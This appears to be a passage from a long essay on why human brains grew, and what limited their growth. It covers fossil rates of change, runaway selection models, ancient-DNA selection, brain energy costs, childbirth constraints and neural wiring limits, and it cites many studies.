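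Gingerich also compared every pair of dated samples and found that the measured rate of change depends heavily on the interval between them. If brain size rises and then falls back, two skulls far apart in time will show little change per generation, however fast it rose and fell. Extrapolating to a single generation gives a rate of 0.15 standard deviations, about the median for studies of living species. Grouping the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, to match the uncertainty in their dates, cuts that estimate to 0.009, and smoothing the groups cuts it to 0.003.

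| Assumed rate | Standard deviations per generation | Time needed for the whole increase |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term fossil average | 0.0001 | 3.2 million years |
| Grouped and smoothed fossils, extrapolated to one generation | 0.003 | 110,000 years |
| Grouped fossils, extrapolated to one generation | 0.009 | 37,000 years |
| Predicted response in red deer | 0.019 | 17,000 years |
| Deer selection differential, human heritability | 0.09 | 3,700 years |
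| Ungrouped fossils, extrapolated to one generation | 0.15 | 2,200 years |

The 0.15 figure is probably much too high. The 98 dated samples average fewer than three skulls each, and people living at the same time can easily differ by a standard deviation, so some of the apparent change between samples must be ordinary variation between individuals. Still, even the lowest of the three extrapolated rates is about 30 times the long-term average.

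### What the gap implies

The breeder's equation can also be used to estimate how strong selection must have been to produce a known rate of change. At a heritability of 0.9, the average rate of change in the fossil record requires a selection differential of little more than 0.0001 standard deviations. Given the variation in modern brain size, parents' brains would have been about 0.015 grams heavier than the average for their generation. If selection had worked only by preventing people with the smallest brains from having children, it would have affected fewer than one person in 30,000 in each generation.

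Such weak selection is unlikely to have pushed steadily in one direction for three million years. In a population of 10,000 breeding adults, chance alone would typically shift the trait's average by about 0.01 standard deviations per generation, roughly 90 times as far as this selection would. The average rate of change is much more likely to be what remained after larger movements in both directions had mostly cancelled out.

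One possible reason for the cancelling is that the benefits of a larger brain only just outweighed the extra food it needed and the more dangerous births it caused. A population would then stay close to the best brain size for its circumstances, and brains would grow only as fast as those circumstances changed. Another possible reason is that selection favoured larger brains in some centuries and smaller ones in others. Selection has changed direction within historical time. In a 2024 preprint on ancient DNA, Akbari, Reich and colleagues report that a variant of the gene *TYK2* that raises the risk of tuberculosis went from about 2% to 9% of the population between 5,500 and 3,000 years ago, then fell back to about 3%. Both explanations could be true, since a change in food supply could easily turn a larger brain from an advantage into a disadvantage.

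Some hominins also kept small brains, so a larger brain was evidently not best for every species. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, *Homo floresiensis* had a brain of about 430 cm³ between roughly 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, yet made sophisticated tools. *Homo naledi*, with a brain of 465 to 610 cm³, lived at the same time as the Neanderthals.

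Brain size grew slowly on average, but the rate appears to have varied. Gingerich finds little change from 3.2 to 2 million years ago, growth over the next half-million years, little change again from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago, and growth after that. The boundaries between these periods are blurred and do not match any simple change in climate, animal life or human behaviour. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also describes uneven growth with repeated standstills.

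In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) argue against long standstills in brain size. They analysed 285 skulls, adjusted for body size and repeated the analysis on 1,000 possible family trees. Brains grew relative to bodies within each species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. They regard this acceleration as consistent with a feedback loop between brains and something like culture or language. Their conclusion differs from Gingerich's partly because he treats all the fossils as one lineage and doesn't adjust for body size.

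Neither analysis could detect a short burst of growth. A period of 100,000 years contains 4,000 generations. At 0.9% per generation, brains could have grown by a tenth in 11 generations and then shrunk again without leaving any sign in the record. Skulls are therefore poor evidence of whether intelligence ever rose rapidly for a short time in a small population.

### Blind, step by step

A gene spreads if it helps its carriers leave more descendants under present conditions, and its usefulness a thousand generations later has no effect. A brain twice the size might have let hominins invent farming, but selection could not favor the first extra 50 cm³ of brain for that reason.

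A genetic variant that makes people better at solving problems will still become rarer if it leaves them with fewer surviving children. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* argues that human-like intelligence is a disadvantage under most conditions, partly because of the emotional and social complexity that comes with it. On this view, other species may have come closer to human-like intelligence than people suppose, and selection removed it. This explanation is hard to test.

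The breeder's equation describes how a population responds to selection on the variation it already has. A lasting increase of 13 standard deviations also needs new mutations, which take a long time to spread. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that a new mutation giving its carriers 1% more children has only about a 2% chance of becoming established, because most new mutations vanish by chance while they are still rare. If it does become established, it takes about 2 ln(2*N*)/*s* generations to spread through a population of *N* people, where *s* is its advantage. For an advantage of 1% and a population of 10,000, that is nearly 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years.

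Many mutations can spread at once if each is useful by itself. But if one is useful only after another has become common, they have to spread one after the other. Ten such mutations in a row, each with a 1% advantage, would take half a million years to spread, even if each appeared as soon as the one before it had become common. A human engineer, by contrast, can design ten parts that work only together and install them on the same day.

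### Brains that drive their own growth

Several biologists have built models in which bigger brains create a need for still bigger ones. In these models, the genetic loop comes closest to self-amplification because more intelligence makes the next round of selection stronger, although no one is deliberately trying to improve brains.

The "Machiavellian intelligence" hypothesis is that people evolved large brains to outwit one another. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) tests whether this could work genetically by simulating groups of 50 to 150 individuals in which males use learned strategies to compete for mates. Genes control how easily a brain learns a strategy and how many strategies it can hold. Both abilities reduce the chance of survival, and either is useless without the other.

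Almost nothing therefore happens for a long time. The runaway starts when one costly ability increases by chance and persists until a mutation supplies the other. With realistic settings, this takes 5,000 to 25,000 generations. Individuals who learn more then get more mates, and both abilities rise quickly in what Gavrilets and Vose call a "cognitive explosion". Even so, large gains take another 5,000 to 10,000 generations, or 125,000 to 250,000 years. An explosion in Good's sense would have to be much faster.

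In Gavrilets and Vose's model, the explosion ends, at least for ease of learning, when the disadvantages of a large brain outweigh the benefit of extra matings. The number of strategies a brain can hold rises to a maximum set in advance, so the model can't show where that growth would have stopped without the limit. Strategies also become simpler during the explosion. Complex ones give the males who know them a bigger advantage, but simple ones spread faster because they are easier to copy. The model isn't meant to explain why only one lineage had such an explosion, and Gavrilets and Vose warn against applying it directly to human history.

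In the cultural brain hypothesis, brains grow to store useful knowledge, whether people discover it alone or copy it from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) simulated 50 groups for 200,000 generations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. In their model, larger brains could hold more knowledge, knowledge improved survival, and groups that knew more could support larger populations, which gave individuals more people to learn from. In most runs, individuals continued to learn mainly by themselves, but in a few, knowledge built up beyond what anyone could plausibly have invented alone, and brains and groups grew with it.

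Several conditions had to hold before that runaway started. Copying had to be almost perfect if the first generation learned only by themselves, but about 85% accuracy was enough if the population already copied a good deal. The ancestors had to be good at discovering things alone, because otherwise there was little worth copying. Knowledge also had to bring a large benefit, as it does where a little skill gives access to a lot of food. And individuals who knew more had to have only slightly more children than the others. When the best-informed individuals had nearly all the children, selection quickly produced large-brained solitary learners, and these populations often died out.

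That last condition conflicts with Gavrilets and Vose's result, in which brains become larger when the winners father more of the children. The results differ because the brains serve different purposes. Competition for mates favors larger brains most when winning brings a large reward, whereas shared knowledge depends on the population still containing good copiers.

Growth in Muthukrishna and colleagues' model stops because the burden of a brain rises with the square of its size, and because there may be too little knowledge to fill a larger one. If a child born with more capacity than its parent copies that parent, the extra capacity is of no use at first, since the parent has nothing more to teach. In the model, a population that loses knowledge or begins to copy less accurately evolves smaller brains. Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger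 brains*, found a similar runaway in a separate simulation. It was more likely when some learned behaviours benefited the individual and others benefited the group.

Piantadosi and Kidd (2016), in *Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants*, propose a feedback loop that requires neither rivals nor culture. Babies with large heads have to be born early to survive birth. Babies born early are helpless and need intelligent parents to keep them alive. Intelligent parents have large brains, and so do their children, who must therefore be born even earlier.

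In Piantadosi and Kidd's model, a child's chance of surviving birth drops once its head exceeds a fixed size, and its risk of death during childhood halves if its parents' intelligence doubles. Populations that begin with small brains and late births evolve even smaller brains and later births. Runaway selection for larger brains and earlier births starts only in a population that already has fairly large brains and early births, and Piantadosi and Kidd leave open how human ancestors reached that point. Nothing in the model stops the runaway, and they assume that other physical and ecological limits do. The simulated populations took off within 100 generations, but this is little evidence of how fast real populations would evolve, because the model gives each child very large random mutations.

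Piantadosi and Kidd tested this by comparing different kinds of primates. They found that those that wean their young later score higher on tests of intelligence, even after allowing for shared ancestry and brain size. They use late weaning as a measure of how helpless the young are, but it might equally result from having a large brain that takes years to mature. It is also uncertain how prematurely humans are born. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* reports that, judged by the share of adult brain size present at birth, human babies arrive seven months early by the standard of other great apes. An older estimate was a full year.

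All three loops take time to start, and all run into trade-offs. They show that runaway brain growth is possible, but many sets of assumptions can produce it, so a runaway in a simulation is weak evidence that it happened in Africa.

### Nature or other people?

González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, asked which pressures would produce a brain of human size and no larger. Their simulated females divide their energy between the brain, the rest of the body and reproduction. The brain acquires skills, which bring in energy either from nature or at the expense of other people. The figures for energy use come from measurements of real humans.

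The model best matched modern human brains and bodies when 60% of the challenges were ecological, such as finding food alone, 30% involved cooperating against nature, 10% involved competition between groups, and almost none involved competition between individuals. Cooperation made brains smaller, because people could rely on their partners' skills instead of growing larger brains themselves. Some versions produced arms races, but these did not lead to stable large brains. When competitors were too clever, food became so hard to get that a large brain was no longer worth maintaining, and females did better by having children early.

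This counts against the Machiavellian hypothesis but doesn't refute it. Males compete for mates in Gavrilets and Vose's model, whereas females compete for energy in González-Forero and Gardner's, so the second model doesn't test the mechanism in the first. In The Scientist's *What Made Human Brains So Big*, the psychologist David Geary calls González-Forero and Gardner's conclusion "surprising and likely premature" and questions whether they have captured how hard it is to live in groups. A good fit also doesn't rule out that a different mixture of pressures would have led to the same brain.

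In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains appeared only when young individuals kept benefiting substantially from each new skill. They suggest that culture, through teaching and language, may have made this possible. Muthukrishna and colleagues regard this model and their own as potentially complementary. If so, the ecological pressure that enlarged human brains depended on having other people to learn from.

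### Did selection continue after the last Ice Age?

Human brains may have become smaller in recent millennia. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives an average of 1,499 cm³ for late Palaeolithic *Homo sapiens*, well above the usual figures for people today. DeSilva and colleagues (2021), in *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, dated the start of the decline to about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people who could draw on the knowledge of a complex society did not need such large brains, and pointed to ants as a parallel.

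Villmoare and Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the same data and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from roughly the last century, leaving few from the period when the change supposedly happened. Complex societies also arose at very different times in different regions, so a single worldwide date makes little sense. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk, but that the timing and cause remained open questions. Gingerich also finds a slight fall since the end of the Ice Age. Some decline seems likely, but the evidence that it happened 3,000 years ago is weak, and smaller bodies might account for part of the decline.

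Ancient DNA gives a more direct view of selection. Geneticists look for variants that are slightly more common in living people with, for example, more years of schooling. They then add up a person's variants, each weighted by its estimated effect, to get a polygenic score. Akbari and colleagues (2024 preprint) compared 8,433 people who lived in Europe and western Asia over the past 14,000 years with 6,510 recent people. They found that selection had favoured combinations of variants that are now associated with higher intelligence-test scores, higher household income and more schooling. Kuijpers and colleagues (2022) also found that polygenic scores for intelligence rose in Europe after farming arrived.

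In modern Iceland, selection has acted against genetic variants associated with more education. Kong and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied about 130,000 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with higher genetic scores for education had fewer children and had them later. The average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade, and Kong and colleagues thought the full genetic component might be falling two to three times as fast. Beauchamp (2016) found selection in the same direction in the United States, equivalent to about a month and a half less schooling per generation.

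The Icelandic score accounted for less than 4% of the differences in schooling. If that whole share were genetic in origin, the fall in the score would lower average schooling by about 0.005 standard deviations per generation. This is tiny over a human lifetime but nearly 50 times the long-term rate at which brains grew. The comparison is only rough because the traits are different, but it shows how quickly selection could undo a genetic gain once intelligence, or something linked to it, no longer led to more children.

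### How far to trust a polygenic score

A score for education reflects more than intelligence. It includes variants that affect patience, health and personality, and some that are merely common in families or regions with better schools. Okbay and colleagues (2022) built a score from three million people's data that predicted 12 to 16% of the differences in years of schooling. The link weakened by roughly half when they took the parents' genes into account. Much of the link therefore comes from the families people grow up in, or from other differences between families.

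Scores also become less accurate in populations unlike the one that supplied the data, which is a serious problem when studying people who lived 8,000 years ago. A variant that helps a child stay in school today might have spread among early farmers because it protected against an infection. Akbari and colleagues say it is unclear which traits were useful in the past.

Geneticists have already made a large mistake of this kind. Several studies had concluded that selection made northern Europeans taller than southern ones. In 2019, Berg and colleagues and Sohail and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from the UK Biobank, a large and more uniform British sample, and most of the evidence disappeared. The earlier researchers had mistaken small differences in ancestry for effects on height. Success at school is harder to measure than height, and its meaning varies more from place to place.

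## What did a larger brain cost the body?

In most simulations of runaway brain growth, the growth stops when the disadvantages of a larger brain outweigh its benefits. Real brains have disadvantages too. They need a constant supply of food, make birth dangerous, and take so long to grow that human children depend on adults for years. How much these disadvantages held back human intelligence depends on whether hominins could find ways to cope with them, and they often could.

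### The energy bill

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the energy the body uses at rest. The share is about 9% in other primates, according to Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012) in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, and 3 to 4% in most mammals, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. Most of this energy goes into sending signals and keeping neurons electrically charged so that they can send more. The body can't cut back on it when food runs short. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* notes that interrupting the supply generally does lasting harm to brain development and mental performance. An animal with a larger brain therefore has to get enough food to supply it even in the worst month of the year.

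*The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts the adult brain's energy use at about 400 kilocalories a day, or 20 watts. If energy use rises in proportion to size, a brain 50% larger would need another 200 kilocalories a day, which is about two bananas, or a tenth of a 2,000-kilocalorie diet. Some estimates are higher. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel estimate 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, or about 520 for a human brain, and *First Bites*, a paper on infant feeding, gives 600. By those estimates, the larger brain would need another 260 or 300 kilocalories a day.

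It is reasonable, but not certain, to assume that a brain's energy use rises in proportion to its size. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* supports this assumption, finding that the energy use of primate brains rises linearly with their volume. Earlier work found that energy use rises with brain mass to the power of 0.85, in which case a brain 50% larger would need only 41% more energy. The increase also depends on which part of the brain grows. According to *From fossils to mind*, the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, holds roughly 80% of the neurons but uses only about 10% of the energy, while the cerebral cortex holds roughly 20% and uses nearly 60%. The average neuron in the cortex therefore uses about 24 times as much energy as the average one in the cerebellum.

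The brain takes a much larger share of the body's energy in childhood than in adulthood. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined scans of brain volume and glucose use to estimate the brain's energy use from birth to adulthood. At birth, the brain uses the equivalent of 52.5% of the body's resting energy in boys and 59.8% in girls. This share peaks at about 66% in early childhood, or about 43% of the child's total daily energy needs. If energy use again rises in proportion to brain size, a brain 50% larger would raise a young child's daily food needs by more than a fifth, and other people would have to provide the extra food.

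Children's bodies grow most slowly at the ages when their brains use the most energy. As the brain's share of energy falls, body growth speeds up again until puberty. Kuzawa and colleagues take this as support for the idea that children grow slowly to free energy for their brains. The match in timing is striking, but it doesn't by itself show that one causes the other. An older estimate put the brain's share of resting energy at 87% in newborns and 44% at age five, which would make the strain greatest at birth. In both estimates, the brain uses a far larger share of energy in small children than in adults.

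### Smaller guts or a bigger budget?

In 1995, Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that smaller guts freed the energy human ancestors needed for larger brains. *Brains and guts in human evolution* sets out the reasoning. Brain tissue uses over 22 times as much energy as the same amount of muscle, yet mammals with large brains for their size don't have higher resting metabolic rates, so the energy must come from savings elsewhere in the body. The gut also uses a lot of energy, and humans have smaller guts than expected for a primate of their size. The energy this saves roughly matches the extra energy the brain uses. But a small gut can't extract much from leaves and tough fruit, so the exchange would have worked only with a richer diet.

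If this trade-off were general, mammals with larger brains should tend to have smaller guts. Navarrete, van Schaik and Isler tested this in 100 mammal species, including 23 primates, in *Energetics and the evolution of human brain size* (2011). They compared organ sizes relative to body mass without fat, because fat uses little energy and some animals carry far more of it than others. They found no inverse relationship between brain size and the size of the gut or any other organ that uses a lot of energy, but mammals with larger brains tended to have less fat.

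That is good evidence against a general rule, but weaker evidence about what happened in one unusual lineage. The guppies that Kotrschal and colleagues bred for larger brains also developed smaller guts, so the exchange is at least possible within a species. In Live Science's *Costs of 'Expensive' Human Brain Still Up For Debate*, Aiello praised the new data set and suggested that a smaller gut might be one of several contributions, along with more body fat and the human way of moving. Navarrete's team proposed possible energy savings of its own, including slower growth and walking on two legs, which takes less energy than knuckle-walking or climbing.

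Human ancestors may also have escaped the problem by using more energy overall. Researchers long estimated daily energy use by adding up the energy used at rest and in various activities, a method that *The Homo erectus Female Revisited* describes as essentially wrong. They can now measure daily energy use directly by giving people or apes water that contains rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. The hydrogen leaves the body only in water, but the oxygen leaves in both water and carbon dioxide. The difference shows how much carbon dioxide the body has produced, and so how much energy it has used.

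*Metabolic acceleration and the evolution of human brain size and life history* (Pontzer, Brown and colleagues, 2016) found that, after adjusting for body size and activity, humans use about 400 kilocalories a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos, 635 more than gorillas and 820 more than orangutans. Much of the difference comes from a higher resting metabolism. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, so the human brain should need roughly 270 kilocalories a day more. The extra energy humans use is enough to supply the larger brain and also to support having children more often.

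*Metabolic scaling, energy allocation tradeoffs, and the evolution of humans' unique metabolism* (Yegian, Heymsfield and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a different comparison. Other primates seem to have to choose between using more energy at rest and using more in activity, whereas humans do both. If these measurements are right, the problem that the expensive-tissue hypothesis was meant to solve was smaller than it looked, because hominins didn't have to take all the energy for their brains from other organs. They did have to eat more, though, and the time an animal can spend eating each day is limited.

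### Hours of chewing

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel turned this limit into an equation. It balances what a primate can eat in a day against what its body and brain use:

*H* × 25.35 × *M*⁰·⁵²⁶ = 70 × *M*⁰·⁷⁵ + 6 × *N*

*H* is the number of hours spent feeding, *M* is body mass in kilograms and *N* is the number of neurons in billions. The left side is the energy eaten, in kilocalories. On the right, the first term is the energy used by the body and the second is the energy used by the brain. Because the exponent of *M* is 0.75 on the right and only 0.526 on the left, a growing body's needs rise faster than the amount it can eat per hour. Beyond a certain size, each extra kilogram leaves less energy for neurons. A primate that feeds for eight hours a day can support at most 53 billion neurons, and only if it weighs no more than 24 kilograms.

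Gorillas weigh about five times that and have an estimated 33 billion neurons. According to the equation, they need 8.8 hours of feeding a day. They average about eight, but sometimes feed for ten. For its brain to make up 2% of its body, as a human's does, a gorilla would need 122 billion more neurons and another two hours and 12 minutes of feeding every day.

For a person of 70 kilograms with 86 billion neurons, the equation gives a little over nine hours. A brain with 50% more neurons would raise this to a little over ten, which Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel treat as the most any primate could manage. *Homo erectus*, with perhaps 62 billion neurons, would have needed more than eight hours. Yet people today spend only about an hour a day eating, according to *First Bites*. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel attribute this to cooking, an idea they take from the anthropologist Richard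 Wrangham. Cooked food is easier to chew and digest, so it yields more energy per mouthful. Cooking would also have freed hours for activities in which a larger brain was useful.

One problem is that the formula for hourly intake comes from living primates that eat mostly plants, while hominins with stone blades could also cut meat from dead antelopes. *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking* objects that the formula leaves out changes in diet such as more animal protein and fat, and replaces it with a model in which some foragers collect more energy per hour than others of the same size. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel accept that raw meat may have helped, but point out that it is hard to chew.

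The equation also looks better tested than it is. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel calculated each species' hourly intake by dividing its estimated energy needs by the hours it spends feeding. The equation gives roughly the right feeding hours for baboons and orangutans partly because they used those hours to derive it.

The other difficulty is the timing of fire use. *Homo erectus* appeared nearly two million years ago, but the ash and burnt bone in South Africa's Wonderwerk Cave are only about a million years old, and evidence of regular fire use is later still. Older hearths may not have survived. The feeding-time argument is fairly convincing that hominins couldn't have supported a human brain on an ape's diet, but much less convincing that cooking first made the difference, rather than hunting, pounding food or digging up tubers.

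### The tight fit at birth

A baby's large head also has to fit through the mother's birth canal. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn argued in 1960 that this conflicted with walking upright, a problem he called the "obstetrical dilemma".

The argument starts with walking, which requires a person to stand on one leg at each step. The hip joint lies to one side of the body's midline, so the pelvis tends to drop on the unsupported side. Muscles on the outside of the standing hip hold it level. If the hip joints were further apart, body weight would act on a longer lever, and these muscles should have to pull harder and use more energy. Efficient walking would therefore favour a narrow pelvis. Hominins were already walking upright when their brains began to get larger, and eventually a newborn's head could only just fit through the birth canal. Many babies now have to turn on the way out, because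 the canal is widest from side to side at the top and from front to back at the bottom. Selection for still larger adult brains then favoured mothers who gave birth earlier, while the baby's head was small enough to fit.

On this account, early birth explains why human babies are helpless. A human newborn's brain is less than 30% of its adult size, compared with about 40% for a newborn chimpanzee's.

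*Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) disputes the last step. Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, compared with 32 for a chimpanzee, and is 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's weight. Human newborns also have brains 47% larger than those of newborn gorillas and weigh twice as much. A human newborn's brain looks undeveloped when measured as a percentage of its adult size because the adult brain is so large.

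Dunsworth and colleagues propose that birth comes when the mother can no longer supply enough energy for the fetus. Over weeks or months, people can rarely use more than 2 to 2.5 times the energy they burn at rest. A pregnant woman reaches about twice her resting rate by the sixth month and then levels off, while the fetus's demands keep growing exponentially. By nine months those demands are about to exceed what she can provide, and one more month would probably be too much. After birth the baby grows more slowly, which keeps both of them within their limits.

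They also calculated how much wider the pelvis would have to be for a baby to reach a chimpanzee's stage of brain development before birth. Assuming a newborn brain of 640 cm³, they found that the birth canal would have to be about three centimetres wider. Some women already have pelves that wide. The assumed brain size is a high estimate, since 640 cm³ is 40% of an adult brain of 1,600 cm³. For an adult brain of 1,300 cm³, the newborn's would be 520 cm³, and the birth canal would need less extra width.

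### Do wide hips make walking harder?

The traditional account depends on wider hips making walking take more energy. Warrener, Lewton and colleagues (2015) were the first to test this directly, in *A Wider Pelvis Does Not Increase Locomotor Cost in Humans*. They measured oxygen use in men and women on a treadmill. Women used 2.19 joules per kilogram per metre when walking and men used 2.14, which is no real difference, and the figures for running were almost identical. In 26 of the volunteers, they also measured the pelvis with MRI scans and the forces on the leg with a plate in the floor. The old model had treated the body as if it were standing still, and they found that the distance between the hip joints did not predict the energy used in walking or even the length of the lever on which body weight acted.

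The volunteers were fit recreational runners aged 20 to 35, and their hip widths varied little, with a standard deviation of about six millimetres. The experiment therefore can't rule out a penalty for much wider hips or for a tired woman carrying a child. In *Testing the limits* (2026), hips 20 to 40% wider needed noticeably more force from the muscles that hold the pelvis level, but the extra energy used was still within the normal variation between people. A wider birth canal may not require wider-set hips. Women in Warrener and colleagues' experiment had more room in the birth canal than the men, but their hip joints were not significantly further apart. *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion* (2026) finds the same pattern and attributes it partly to the ball of the hip joint being smaller in women.

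So the pelvis probably doesn't stay narrow to save energy in walking. Something else must keep it narrow, because births would be safer if it were wider. Dunsworth and colleagues suggest that a wider pelvis might make people slower or less steady, put more strain on their knees, or raise the risk of prolapse, in which organs sag into the vagina. Any of these could restore a version of Washburn's dilemma.

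Their own account has weaknesses too. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* points out that mothers reach their highest sustained energy use while breastfeeding, so pregnancy may not have pushed them to their limit. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* accepts that human pregnancy is not unusually short but argues that the dilemma remains, because energy and the need to fit through the birth canal could both have influenced when birth happens. That seems the most sensible position. Both accounts hold that a mother can contribute only so much to her baby's brain before birth, but they differ over what sets the limit.

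### Growing the brain after birth

A limit on brain size at birth need not limit adult brain size, because the brain can grow afterwards. A human newborn has a brain of 350 to 400 cm³, which will grow by more than twice that amount after birth. If adult brains were 50% larger, at 1,950 cm³, and newborns' heads stayed the same size, the newborn brain would be 19% of its adult size. Mothers would not need wider hips or longer pregnancies, but babies would be born even further from maturity.

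Other people had to help support that growth. A young chimpanzee can cling to its mother while she feeds, but a human baby has to be carried, and for a long time it can't do anything useful. Humans are also the only primates that wean their young before they can forage for themselves. This lets a mother have another baby sooner, but leaves her with several dependent children at once. In two hunter-gatherer societies in South America, couples with dependent children had help from an average of 1.3 adults who weren't raising children of their own. A larger brain therefore depended on social arrangements that could survive the death of a parent or a bad hunting season.

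Childhood lasts longer as well. In Harvard University's *Inquiry & Impact*, Kuzawa links the slow growth of children's bodies to increasingly demanding learning, which delayed maturity and so gave children still more time to learn. The delay may have been worthwhile for the individual, but it slows the genetic loop. Wild chimpanzees usually first give birth at about 14, and women in hunter-gatherer societies at about 19. If a larger brain delayed parenthood by another five years, generation time would rise from 25 years to 30, and 300,000 years would contain 10,000 generations instead of 12,000.

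Self-amplification works best when each gain shortens the time to the next, but here each gain would lengthen the next generation. The effect is modest, though. Chimpanzees start having children earlier than humans, but they have them slowly over long lives, so their average generation time is also about 25 years. Losing one generation in six does not explain why the remaining generations produced so little amplification.

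### Barriers and prices

Before safe surgery, a head too large for the mother's pelvis blocked the birth and could kill both mother and baby. The energy a mother could sustain also firmly limited how much the fetus could grow in the womb. On a diet of raw plants, feeding time was nearly as firm a limit. But these limits applied to particular bodies and diets, which changed over hundreds of thousands of years, and none of them fixed the size of an adult brain. They evidently did not rule out brains larger than ours, since Neanderthals and late Ice Age *Homo sapiens* had them without farming or surgeons.

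Most of the remaining demands of a larger brain could be met, and some are now much easier to meet. For anyone with a reliable food supply, 200 kilocalories a day is now trivial. Caesarean sections deliver about a fifth of the world's babies, including some whose heads would not have fitted through the birth canal. The time people take to grow up and have children has not shortened in the same way. Better nutrition brings puberty forward, but people in rich countries spend longer in education and have children later than hunter-gatherers did.

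Cheap food doesn't make brains larger by itself, because genes largely determine how big a well-nourished child's brain will grow. Extra food can prevent stunted brain growth in a malnourished child, but giving a well-fed child another 200 kilocalories a day will mostly produce fat. Richer diets may even have worsened an old problem, difficult childbirth. Dunsworth and colleagues suggest that mothers now eat more and have larger babies, and that selection has not had time to widen the pelvis to match.

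Abundant food doesn't make selection favour larger brains either. It removes a penalty that people with genes for larger brains used to suffer, but gives them no advantage in raising children. It also keeps alive many people who would once have needed intelligence to find food. Abundance is also so recent that even at 0.9% per generation, a fast rate that selection could in theory achieve, brains would have grown by less than 4% in a century of plenty.

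## Would a still larger brain have been more intelligent?

A larger brain would probably have been somewhat more intelligent, but the gain would have been small for the amount of tissue added. Across species, brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain is well over 100 times the size of a mouse's, yet cows don't seem any cleverer. Much of a large animal's extra brain tissue serves its larger body, which has more skin to monitor and more muscle to control. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the journalist Douglas Fox considers what would limit a larger human brain apart from the problem of birth. It would use more energy, much of it for communication between neurons, which also becomes harder as brains grow.

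### Longer wires

A neuron sends signals along its axon, a thin fibre that can reach distant parts of the brain, and in a larger brain those signals have further to travel. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) reports that the fastest axons carry a signal across the cortex in 1 to 5 milliseconds. If the upper figure applies to a human brain, which is about 14 centimetres wide, the signal travels at 28 metres per second. A brain of the same shape with 50% more volume would be only about 14% wider, because width rises with the cube root of volume. At the same speed, a signal would cross it in 5.7 milliseconds.

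Axons without myelin, a fatty insulation, carry signals far more slowly. At 1 metre per second, a signal would take 140 milliseconds to cross the present brain and 160 to cross the larger one. The extra 20 milliseconds matter little for one message, but they add up when distant areas must exchange many messages in turn.

Thicker axons carry signals faster but use more energy. Fox reports that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster, so speed rises with roughly the square root of width. To keep the crossing time unchanged in the larger brain, an axon would have to be 31% wider as well as 14% longer. It would then use 50% more energy, in line with the growth of the brain, but take up nearly twice as much space. Axons with myelin would need only 50% more space, because their speed rises roughly in proportion to their width. Delay is therefore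 a fairly minor problem for a brain 50% larger, at least on its fastest routes.

The number of connections is a bigger problem. If every one of *U* processing units has its own fibre to every other unit, the brain needs *U*(*U* − 1) fibres. A hundred units need 9,900 and 150 need 22,350, so 50% more units require 126% more fibres. Real brains connect each unit to only some of the others. Hofman estimates that each module in the human cortex connects to about a thousand others, and that a signal takes about two steps on average to get from one module to another.

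As brains get larger, their wiring grows faster than the parts it connects. The human cortex has about three times as many processing units as a rhesus monkey's but six times as many myelinated axons. Across monkeys, apes and humans, grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections, grows almost in proportion to brain volume. White matter, which consists of the long-range axons, grows with brain volume to the power of 1.24. A brain 50% larger would therefore have about 49% more grey matter and 65% more white matter. Hofman predicts that white matter would fill half of a 3,000 cm³ brain, compared with about a third of today's human brain.

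Large brains save wiring by grouping neurons with similar functions into modules and by giving the two hemispheres different tasks. Biologists once regarded this specialisation as a sign of intelligence. Mark Changizi, a neurobiologist whom Fox interviewed, thinks it is mostly a way of coping with the brain's size.

Cutting long connections may also reduce intelligence. Emiliano Santarnecchi found that people whose brain areas communicate through fewer intermediate areas tend to have higher IQs. In a study of only 29 people, Edward Bullmore and colleagues found that those with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory. These are correlations, so they don't prove that more direct communication makes people more intelligent.

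A brain could add neurons without lengthening its axons by making the neurons smaller, but thin axons are noisy. Neurons produce electrical signals by opening and closing ion channels, which are protein gates that heat can open at random. One accidental opening makes no difference in a thick axon, which has many channels, but it can set off a false signal in a very thin one. Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to use at a width of 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than a hundred. Even so, Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit on what brains can do and expects diminishing returns instead.

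### Where growth might stop helping

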